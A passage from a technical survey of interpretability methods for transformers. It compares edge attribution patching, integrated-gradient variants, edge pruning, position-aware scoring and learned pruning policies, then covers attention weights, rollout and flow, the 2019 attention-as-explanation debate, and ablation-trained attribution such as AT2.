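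Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge for a pair of prompts, however many edges there are, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all receivers. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that, averaged over their tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, including ACDC.

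Building a circuit from the edges with the largest absolute scores can leave components with no path to the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead start with only the logits and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into the circuit built so far. Using absolute scores keeps components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

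### When the gradient is flat

EAP is exact only if the output changes in a straight line between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose the output depends on an edge's message x through f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let x be 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Then

true change = f(0) − f(2) = 0 − 1 = −1

EAP estimate = (0 − 2) × f′(2) = −2 × 0 = 0

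EAP misses the edge because a small change around x = 2 has no effect. It can also overestimate an edge. If x is 0.5 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted run, the output rises by 0.5, but EAP predicts a rise of 2.5. A similar flattening occurs in attention heads. Once a head puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to its query barely changes the attention weights, even if a large change would shift its attention to another token.

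The remedy is to average the gradients at several points between the two runs. At x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and −2 × 0.5 gives the correct change of −1.

Hanna and colleagues call their version EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of input tokens. They blend the embeddings of the clean prompt, e, with those of the corrupted prompt, e′, and run the model on m blends:

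score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Their points include the clean end but not the corrupted end. With m = 5, the example would use x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the estimate would be −0.8. With m = 1, EAP-IG is the same as EAP. They used m = 5, which makes EAP-IG take about five times as long as EAP, and found that three steps would probably have been enough. A simpler method, which averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of their six tasks.

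Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence from the clean output as the measure, because its gradient isn't zero on the blended prompts. In the clean run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses EAP-IG to trace how edits to a model's activations change whether it refuses requests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses EAP-IG and describes an alternative called relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that divides the output among the components of each layer and preserves the total from one layer to the next.

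### Why the scores need not add up

A score describes the effect of changing one edge, but extracting a circuit changes thousands of edges together. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) derive how the effect of changing two edges together can differ from their individual effects when both feed the same input of a component.

Let u be the clean input, and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to it from corrupting each edge. Write M(u) for the measured behaviour as a function of this input, with the rest of the model running normally. The interaction between the edges is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

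I = M(u + d₁ + d₂) − M(u + d₁) − M(u + d₂) + M(u)

If I is zero, the separate effects add up. To find what determines I, let each change grow from nothing to full strength, with s and r running from 0 to 1:

Ψ(s, r) = M(u + s·d₁ + r·d₂)

The four terms of I are the values of Ψ at the corners of a square, so that I = Ψ(1, 1) − Ψ(1, 0) − Ψ(0, 1) + Ψ(0, 0). Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each direction gives

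I = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²Ψ/∂s∂r ds dr = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ d₁ᵀ H(u + s·d₁ + r·d₂) d₂ ds dr

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the input changes. For small changes, H stays close to its value Q at the clean input, so

I ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂

with an error that shrinks with the cube of the changes' size. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it has no term for this interaction. The approximation requires M to be smooth, which rules out functions with a kink such as min(x, 1), but the definition of I applies to those too.

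Two small examples show the error in both directions. In each, two edges carry the values a and b, which are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output is a × b (an AND gate) in the first example and min(a + b, 1) (an OR gate) in the second. The EAP-IG scores assume a large number of steps.

| Output | Effect of corrupting one edge | Effect of corrupting both | EAP score per edge | EAP-IG score per edge |
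|---|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| min(a + b, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

For a × b, the separate effects add up to −2 and the joint effect is −1, so I = −1 − (−2) = 1. The formula gives the same value: d₁ is (−1, 0), d₂ is (0, −1), and the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which is 1. For min(a + b, 1), the separate effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is −1, so I = −1. In both cases EAP matches the result of patching each edge alone, so its error here comes from treating the edges separately, not from using the gradient.

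The EAP-IG scores add up to the joint effect in both cases, but they are also the same in both, so we can't tell from them whether the model needs both edges or whether either one is enough. Tan and colleagues make the more general point that averaging gradients can capture curvature but spreads the effect over single edges without identifying the pairs responsible. To address this, they train a graph network that takes neighbouring edges into account, while *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the gradient estimate.

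Edges that follow one another can also interact in a way the derivation doesn't cover. Corrupting the later edge can overwrite any change caused by corrupting the earlier one.

### Similar overlap, different faithfulness

Researchers first judged EAP by how much its circuits overlapped with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour. They built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and the results of actually patching each edge. For each circuit, they corrupted everything outside it and measured the circuit's performance on the task. Their faithfulness score uses the same scale as a patching effect, with 0 for the full model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 for its performance on clean ones.

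The difference between EAP and EAP-IG was largest for subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits had a faithfulness score of zero until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, while the other methods all gave it a high score. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges, so they received only corrupted input.

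The gap was smaller on other tasks. EAP-IG scored about 0.1 higher on small circuits for Greater-Than, which asks the model to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. It scored at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size when the model had to name a capital's country. Both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 on indirect object identification when using the logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

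Measuring overlap with the known circuits did not reveal these failures. The smallest EAP circuit to include at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness score of 0. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than scored 51%. A circuit can contain the right components but lack the edges that carry information to them. The known circuit for indirect object identification also leaves out MLP blocks, so overlap with it can't reveal a missing edge to the first MLP block.

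A reference circuit found by real patching has the same limitation. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges was much less faithful than EAP-IG's, even though EAP's circuit overlapped more with the patching circuit. Overlap counts every edge equally, but losing one important edge can disable the whole circuit.

The reason EAP-IG works better is less clear. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching effects on every task, always higher than EAP's. Yet its total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the ranking from patching. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 edges, and Hanna and colleagues conclude that it more accurately ranks the most important edges. Khadka cites their work as evidence that attribution scores correlate only weakly with true effects, but that description fits the rankings better than the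 scores.

EAP-IG sometimes outperformed the patching results it was meant to approximate. On a task of naming an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, which neither set of patching scores did. Hanna and colleagues warn that the circuit may be missing components that lower performance. Redundancy is another possible explanation, because averaged gradients give some credit to both edges of an OR gate.

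The advantage over EAP also appeared in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, though these tests used only 100 examples per task. In these larger models, the slowest step was measuring the circuits' faithfulness, not scoring the edges.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), doesn't score edges separately. It gives each edge e a mask value z_e between 0 and 1 and sends a mixture of the two runs along it:

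message = z_e × clean message + (1 − z_e) × corrupted message

Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a constraint limits the number of edges:

1 − (edges kept / all edges) ≥ c

With c = 0.94, for example, at most 6% of the edges may remain. The final circuit keeps the edges whose mask values are close to 1. Because training scores each edge with the others partly removed, it can reveal edges that matter only in combination with another.

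This takes far more computation than a few backward passes. The researchers used 32 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs for CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. They acknowledge that EAP is faster on small datasets, and suggest running a fast method such as EAP first. They also acknowledge that circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges, and that a circuit with perfectly faithful outputs can misrepresent how the full model computes them.

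Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They used EAP with a low threshold to discard the least promising edges, set the initial mask values from the EAP scores, and applied edge pruning to the remaining edges. The table shows their results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed.

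| Method | Runtime | Logit difference | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | 3.13 | not reported |
| Edge pruning | 2,921 s | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 s | 3.42 | 0.188 |

The hybrid had nearly the same faithfulness as edge pruning and took 46% less time, but it took almost 400 times as long as EAP. It kept the S-Inhibition Heads, while EAP dropped some of them at this circuit size because their individual scores were low. The experiment covers only one task and one small model, and it doesn't include EAP-IG, which would probably have taken about 20 seconds.

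### Keeping token positions apart

The methods so far usually combine an edge's scores from all token positions, which can misrepresent its importance in two ways. An edge that scores 3 at one position and −3 at another gets a combined score of 0, although it matters at both. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions also outranks an edge that scores 8 at the one position that determines the answer.

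Haklay and colleagues measured both distortions on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. When they prevented scores from cancelling across positions, 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% changed. When they ranked edges by their largest score at any position instead of their total, 17.5% changed. Fewer than 4% changed when they used the same ranking method on different samples of prompts.

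Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores connections separately at each token position. It also scores the connections between positions inside attention heads, where the EAP formula doesn't apply. To score the effect of the key at "Mary" on a head's output at the last token, PEAP recomputes that output with the corrupted key and multiplies the change by the gradient at the head's output. The recomputed attention weights are exact, and the gradient approximates only the later steps, so a head with saturated attention causes less error.

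Positions are easy to match if all prompts have the same length, as in Greater-Than. For other tasks, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labeled spans, so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. They call this division a schema. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, can write the schema and apply it to each prompt. The results improved when the model also received a list of the tokens with the largest gradients. On Greater-Than, the list led it to separate the first two digits of the start year from the last two, as the human schema did.

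Circuits from PEAP reproduced the model's top answer with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored positions, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Some of the reduction was inevitable, because a circuit that ignores positions must include each edge at every position. The automatic schemas did about as well as those made by humans. However, the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so sentences beginning "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate circuits if Mary is the right answer in both.

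### Reusing a search procedure

All of these searches start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, to produce one pruning policy for many behaviours in GPT-2 small. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the outgoing edges of one component, or stops. One forward pass then measures the faithfulness f of what remains. The reward is the increase in

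Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, τ is now the target faithfulness, and w and λ are fixed weights. The policy therefore gains by removing edges but pays a large penalty if faithfulness falls below the target.

Khadka trained the policy on variants of three tasks and tested it on seven new behaviours. Brief extra training on each new behaviour usually improved the circuits. For a simple syllogism, it reduced the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290 and raised faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.92. The table compares circuit sizes at a target faithfulness of 0.9, with forward passes in brackets. The policy received the extra training for the last two behaviours.

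| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 211 edges (11,918) | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges (2,528) |
| Greater-Than | 84 edges (4,383) | 100 edges | 464 edges (2,529) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges (7,682) | not reached with 3,000 edges | 290 edges (2,446) |
| Country's capital | not reached | not reached with 3,000 edges | 650 edges at 0.89 (2,364) |

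The EAP-IG results use the logit difference. With KL divergence instead, EAP-IG reached the faithfulness target for capitals using 3,000 edges. The policy's circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0.96, so it is larger partly because it exceeds the target.

The policy does more than follow the EAP-IG ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in its circuits would be missing from a circuit of the same size built from the highest-scoring edges, and removing these edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. But the pass counts in the table exclude about 600,000 passes for the original training and about 40,000 for each round of extra training. Without extra training, the policy uses roughly 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC, so it would take about 100 behaviours to make up for the original training. With extra training, it uses more passes than ACDC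 every time. Khadka also had to leave out one well-known behaviour, induction, because its circuit needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

### Choosing a method

ACDC is practical to run for a single behaviour in a model the size of GPT-2 small, and it usually gives the smallest circuit. Because it can discard one of two interchangeable edges, a researcher who wants a complete map should repeat the search by denoising or in a different order.

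Testing edges one at a time is impractical in a model with billions of parameters, and EAP-IG is the better starting point. It takes little more compute than EAP and avoids some of its worst failures. Measuring faithfulness takes longer than scoring, so most of the compute should go to testing circuits of several sizes and patching the highest-scoring edges directly. If the prompts share a structure, scoring each position separately is also worthwhile because it keeps scores from canceling across positions and gives a more specific map.

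EAP-IG works best for behaviours that depend on a few strong edges. If its circuit needs thousands of edges to reach an acceptable faithfulness, edge pruning may find a smaller one, provided there is enough data and GPU memory. Running EAP-IG first with a generous threshold should reduce the computation that pruning needs, although Gu and colleagues tested this approach only with EAP. A learned policy makes sense only for studying very many behaviours in the same model.

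Matched prompts can be hard to write, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes for natural text and tasks with several steps. In these cases, gradient scores can use average activations instead. Haklay and colleagues used averages for sentences about gender and professions, where each choice of corrupted prompt would have revealed a different part of the mechanism.

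## Reading influence from raw attention weights

A transformer computes attention weights in every forward pass, so reading them needs no extra runs, gradients or corrupted prompts. The weights also seem to show influence directly, because each one gives the share that one position takes from another. By the mid-2010s, researchers were presenting them as explanations of a model's output. Comparisons with other measures have since shown that attention can pick out the right kind of input but still rank individual inputs badly.

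### Why a weight is not an effect

Write α_j for a head's attention weight on position j, v_j for the value vector there and W for the head's output matrix. Position j then adds to the residual stream

c_j = α_j · W v_j

Suppose a head reads from two tokens, A and B:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of W v | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

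Token A receives nine times as much attention as B, but B contributes more than five times as much to the stream. The length of c_j is one form of value-weighted attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed this measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) and applied it to BERT. Many of BERT's heads put most of their weight on punctuation and sentence separators, but the vectors at those positions were short, so they contributed little. Attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is useful to a head, it may put its weight where it affects the output least.

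A long contribution can still have no effect on the behaviour under study. Let u be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". Ignoring the final normalisation, the direct effect of position j on the logit difference is the dot product c_j · u. If B's vector is at right angles to u, B's direct effect is zero. If u has length 1, A's direct effect is 0.09 when its vector points along u and −0.09 when it points the opposite way. The sign of this product separates the Name Mover Heads from the Negative Name Mover Heads. Later layers may also turn B's contribution into something that affects the answer, which only an intervention can reveal.

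The effect of a weight also depends on where the attention would otherwise go. Moving an amount δ of attention from position j to position k changes the head's output by

δ · W(v_k − v_j)

Shifting attention weight from one token to another doesn't change a head's output if the two tokens have equal value vectors. A head that attends to many tokens with similar value vectors can therefore have a striking attention pattern that makes little difference to its output.

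Finally, a token can matter because it determines where a head attends. In the running example, the second "John" affects where the Name Mover Heads attend through the S-Inhibition Heads, but the Name Mover Heads' attention weight on "Mary" doesn't show this influence.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

By layer 6 of a deep transformer, the residual stream at the position of "Mary" also contains information that earlier heads brought there from other tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens.

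Attention rollout first averages the attention matrices of all heads in layer l to get a matrix A_l. It then averages A_l with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's content past the layer, and multiplies the results:

Â_l = ½(A_l + I)

R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

Entry (i, j) of R is the score of input token j for position i in the last layer. Consider an invented model with two layers and three tokens, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones:

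| Reading position | A₁ | Â₁ | A₂ | Â₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

The scores for position 3, where the model makes its prediction, come from the last row of Â₂:

0 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.22, 0.30, 0.48)

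Position 3 does not attend to token 1 in layer 2, but token 1's rollout score is 0.22. Of this, 0.16 comes through position 2, which attended to token 1 in layer 1, and 0.06 comes from position 3's own attention to token 1 in layer 1.

Attention flow treats the entries of the Â matrices as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between position 3 and each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For token 1, the route through position 2 has capacities 0.4 and 0.4 and carries 0.4, while the route through position 3 has capacities 0.6 and 0.1 and carries 0.1. The total flow is therefore 0.5.

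| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rollout | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The flow method solves a separate maximum-flow problem for each token, so its scores don't sum to one and it is much slower than multiplying matrices. The three methods rank the tokens differently although they use the same weights.

Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention, rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. They compared each method's scores with the effect of blanking out each token. Raw attention correlated well with this effect in the first layer (about 0.7), but not at all in the last. Rollout and flow still had a clear positive correlation with it when traced back from the last layer.

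Both methods still use only attention weights. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) notes that rollout omits the value and output matrices, normalisation and the MLP blocks. If the value vector of token 1 were zero in layer 1 of the example, position 3 would receive no content from it, but its rollout score would still be 0.22. The scores also can't be negative, so neither method can show that a token lowered the answer's logit. Both count all heads in a layer equally, although researchers can use ablations to learn how much each head should count. The factor of one half for the residual stream is set by convention rather than measured in the model.

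That factor becomes important in deep models. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. To see how much the rollout scores depend on the position doing the reading, they computed

κ(R) = ½ · max over i, k of Σ_j |R_ij − R_kj|

which is 0 if all rows of R are identical and 1 if at least two rows have nothing in common. The last column below gives the value that κ would have if every head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. In that case, each layer halves the difference between rows, so κ is 2^(−L) for L layers.

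| Layers | Measured κ | κ with even attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

At 11 layers, rollout gives nearly the same score to every position. The measured values are close to those for even attention, so most of this convergence probably comes from the repeated averaging with the identity rather than from anything the model learned. Predictive accuracy hardly changed with depth (R² stayed between about 0.68 and 0.70), so the models retained differences between measurements that no longer appeared in their rollout matrices.

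The shared row that remains does depend on training. Its total absolute difference from an even distribution was about 0.15 in trained models and 0.018 in untrained ones. On average, between 50% and 78% of its six highest-scoring measurements, depending on depth, were also in the top six from a gradient-based method. Over all 72 measurements, however, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Neither ranking comes from an intervention, so comparing them can't establish which is closer to the truth.

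### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested a kind of text classifier that was common before transformers. A recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital records.

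Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was generally below 0.5.

They then changed the attention weights while keeping the word vectors fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 on the classification tasks. For many texts, they found very different weights. They argued that if different weights give the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

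Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In their recurrent models it stayed the same in roughly nine out of ten cases, although removing the highest weight changed the class more often than removing a random one. When they removed weights in order until the class changed, starting with the largest often took many more removals than following a gradient-based order. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

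Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones to check whether the classifiers needed attention. On one news task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights has little effect on such a task, so that task is a poor test of whether attention can explain anything. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did contribute there.

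Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for a new attention pattern for each text, and that no trained model had produced those patterns. They instead trained whole models to give the same predictions as the originals with different attention. They then used the weights from both kinds of model in a simple network that processes each word without its context. On long film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of about 0.9 and the alternative weights about 0.7. The original weights therefore carried more information than the alternatives about which words mattered for the task.

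The two sides were partly answering different questions. A different attention pattern that gives the same output shows that more than one pattern could explain the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the model used its own pattern. The gradient comparison is also weaker evidence than it seems, because gradients can mispredict the effect of a large change. Serrano and Smith's test comes closest to measuring faithfulness as agreement with interventions. In that test, high weights mattered more than random ones on average, but ranking the weights did not reliably predict what would change the decision.

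### What carries over to transformers

The 2019 figures come from classifiers with one attention layer just before the output, so they can't be used as estimates for a transformer with many heads in many layers. But the main cause of the mismatch also applies to transformers. In the recurrent classifiers, each vector already contained information about neighbouring words, so the weight on a position didn't apply only to the word there. Jain and Wallace found higher correlations with a simpler network that processed each word separately. A transformer mixes information between positions again in every layer, which suggests that its attention weights become less informative with depth.

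Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict the next values of simulated time series. They generated the data from a known causal graph, in which each variable depended on certain past values of others. They then tried to recover the graph from attention weights and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the attention and MLP blocks. Attention weights recovered the graph much better in one-layer transformers than in deep ones, where they revealed little of it. They also agreed better with relevance propagation in one-layer transformers. On nonlinear and long-range data, relevance propagation recovered the graph more accurately from deeper models than from shallower ones, so attention's poor results in deep models were not simply due to those models having learned less.

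This test judges explanations against the graph that generated the data, not against the effect of interventions on the model. The two can differ. When Wang and colleagues hid some variables in their time series, the transformers tended to learn spurious links. An explanation that faithfully reported such a link would count as an error in this test.

Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative patterns is harder to apply to transformers. They could change the attention weights without changing the attention layer's inputs. In a transformer, changing the weights in one layer alters the queries, keys and values in all later layers, so the whole pattern cannot be replaced while the rest of the computation stays fixed. Serrano and Smith's removal test applies directly, because setting one weight to zero in a transformer ablates the edge between two token positions in one head.

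### Recent comparisons with interventions

Attention and patching can disagree even in a two-layer transformer. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to predict whether the rank of an elliptic curve (an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b) is 0 or 1. The rank describes how many rational solutions the equation has. The input is a list of 128 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈, computed from the curve. The model was right for about 99% of curves.

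Konda patched the activations at each input position from a rank-0 curve into a rank-1 curve and averaged the effects over 200 pairs. The table compares some of these effects with the average attention from one first-layer head.

| Input | Patching effect | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 (largest) | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a₇ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

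This head gives almost no attention to the input with the largest effect, and the input it attends to most is not among the ten with the largest effects. Attention does reveal a broader pattern. In Konda's 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions, whose numbers determine all the others, than to composite ones. Even so, the composite-position inputs a₉, a₂₅ and a₂₆ were among the ten with the largest effects in the model that Konda patched.

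This evidence is limited because other heads may read a₃₁, and because even the largest effect is only 3.4% of the difference between the two kinds of curve, so the ranking depends on small differences. The patching results also seem inconsistent with another of Konda's findings. Several neurons in the second MLP block weight the inputs almost exactly as a known formula does, with the weight on aₚ, the number at prime p, proportional to log(p)/p. Since aₚ can be as large as 2√p, its largest possible contribution is 1.45 for p = 11 and 1.23 for p = 31, so by this formula a₁₁ should matter slightly more than a₃₁. The inconsistency may arise because positive and negative effects cancel in the average over pairs. Attention clearly failed to predict the patching effects, but the model may still use a₁₁.

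Rollout has done better in a small vision transformer. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a 12-layer model to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers. They ranked the pixels of each image by importance, set them to zero in that order and tracked the probability of the predicted class. The area under the resulting curve, called the deletion AUC, is low if the ranking puts the decisive pixels first. For one trained model, the results were:

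| Ranking of pixels | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 |
| RISE | 0.093 |

Grad-CAM combines a layer's activations using their gradients. It was designed for convolutional networks and did no better here than a random order, so comparing rollout with a random order is more useful than comparing it with Grad-CAM. RISE, which records the model's output on 4,000 randomly masked versions of the image, found the decisive pixels far better than rollout did but needed much more computation. Tracing attention through all layers, as rollout does, worked better than using the last layer's attention weights alone. Averaged over three training runs, the deletion AUC (lower is better) was 0.211 for rollout and 0.367 for the last layer.

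Rollout's performance relative to Grad-CAM depended on what replaced the pixels. When Jia and colleagues used zeros, rollout on the vision transformer scored much better than Grad-CAM on three other networks. When they used blurred pixels, rollout's score rose to 0.693 (lower is better), which was worse than Grad-CAM's on two of those networks (0.559 and 0.681). Blurring may leave part of a small defect visible, which would penalise a ranking that had located the defect correctly.

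On photographs of industrial products, using pretrained models, rollout scored 0.770 even with zeros, while RISE scored 0.656 on the same transformer. Rollout's heatmaps did a poor job of identifying the pixels that the model relied on, even though they overlapped more with the actual defects than any other method's did in that experiment.

A more direct test is to change the attention weights themselves. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, did this in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from a whole table at once. Each column is a token, and so is the target, the quantity to predict. They added a bias, usually 2, to selected attention scores before the softmax, which turns scores into weights. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight relative to an unboosted token's by e², or about 7.4.

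Directing the target's attention towards its known causes or other closely related columns improved predictions on synthetic data whose distribution had shifted. The gain was small (0.011 in AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes) but statistically clear, and directing attention according to a random graph produced no gain. Changing the attention between the other columns had almost no effect on predictions. Rollout multiplies the target's attention and the attention between other columns together, and treats them as equally important.

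These experiments show which changes in attention affect TabPFN's predictions, but not whether its original weights rank the columns correctly. On one hospital dataset, Li and colleagues found that steering attention made no difference once they had restricted the table to relevant columns. Shifting attention among informative columns may change the weights a lot without changing the prediction.

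### When attention is a usable first guess

Raw attention is most useful where little computation follows it, as in one-layer models and in heads of deeper models that write directly to the output at the position of the prediction. Path patching can identify such heads, as it did for the Name Mover Heads, and their attention patterns then help to explain what they do. Each position's direct effect can be calculated by multiplying its attention weight by its value vector and the output matrix, then projecting the result onto the logit direction. This takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to use the raw weight alone when these vectors are available.

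Researchers can also use attention weights to answer broad questions, such as whether a model attends mainly to primes or to names. To rank input tokens in a model with several layers, rollout is a better starting point than the last layer's weights, but in deep models its scores may hardly depend on the query position. Some newer models also attend over their own earlier layers, and those weights apply to layers rather than tokens.

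Whichever version a researcher uses, they can check it by intervening on the tokens it ranks. Testing a claim about one head means blocking its attention to a position and measuring the change in the logit difference, while testing a claim about a token's total effect means patching that token from a matched prompt. The test should include a random sample of low-ranked tokens, because checking only the top-ranked ones would have missed a₃₁. If removing the top-ranked tokens changes the output no more than removing random ones, the map is uninformative. A ranking that holds for only one kind of replacement value needs further testing.

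Patching every position in a prompt of a few hundred tokens takes only a few hundred runs, so filtering positions by attention first is unnecessary. Using attention weights to choose which positions to patch saves the most work on long inputs.

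## Training a predictor of influence on ablations or known circuits

Researchers can use ablations to learn how much weight to give each attention head, whereas rollout counts every head equally. After doing this once for a model, they can estimate which tokens influenced a new output without more ablations. Researchers apply a similar idea to the computation graph. They train a predictor on models whose circuits they know, then use it to look for circuits in other models.

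### A surrogate for a single prompt

Suppose a model has summarised a news article, and a researcher wants to know which parts of the article influenced one sentence of the summary. Call that sentence Y and the parts of the article sources. A source can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. The researcher removes about half of the sources at random, records the probability the model now gives to Y, and repeats this with other random selections. She then gives each source s a weight w_s, chosen so that

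predicted(v) = Σ w_s · v_s

follows the measured results as closely as possible. Here v_s is 1 if source s stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. This function is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for how the real model responds to ablations, and w_s is the influence score of source s.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use surrogates of this kind as the reference method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, with 32 to 256 ablations per prompt. A long article has more tokens than there are ablations, so they fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This works because a sentence usually depends on only a few sources. The weights apply to only one prompt, so each new prompt needs its own ablations.

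### AT2: one coefficient for each head

AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, calculates the weights from the model's attention. For each head h, it first averages the attention that the head gave to source s while the model was generating Y:

a_h(s) = (1/|Y|) Σ_j Σ_i α_h(j, i)

where j runs over the tokens of Y, i runs over the tokens of s, and α_h(j, i) is the head's attention weight on token i when the model generated token j. The influence score is

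score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(s)

summed over all heads in all layers. Each head has one learned coefficient θ_h, which is the same for every prompt. Training has three steps:

1. Take 2,000 prompts with the model's responses, and treat sentences of the responses as Y.
2. For each prompt, mask every token with probability ½, so that no head in any layer can read it, and record the probability p of Y. Do this 32 times.
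3. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent until the summed scores of the unmasked tokens correlate as strongly as possible with log(p / (1 − p)).

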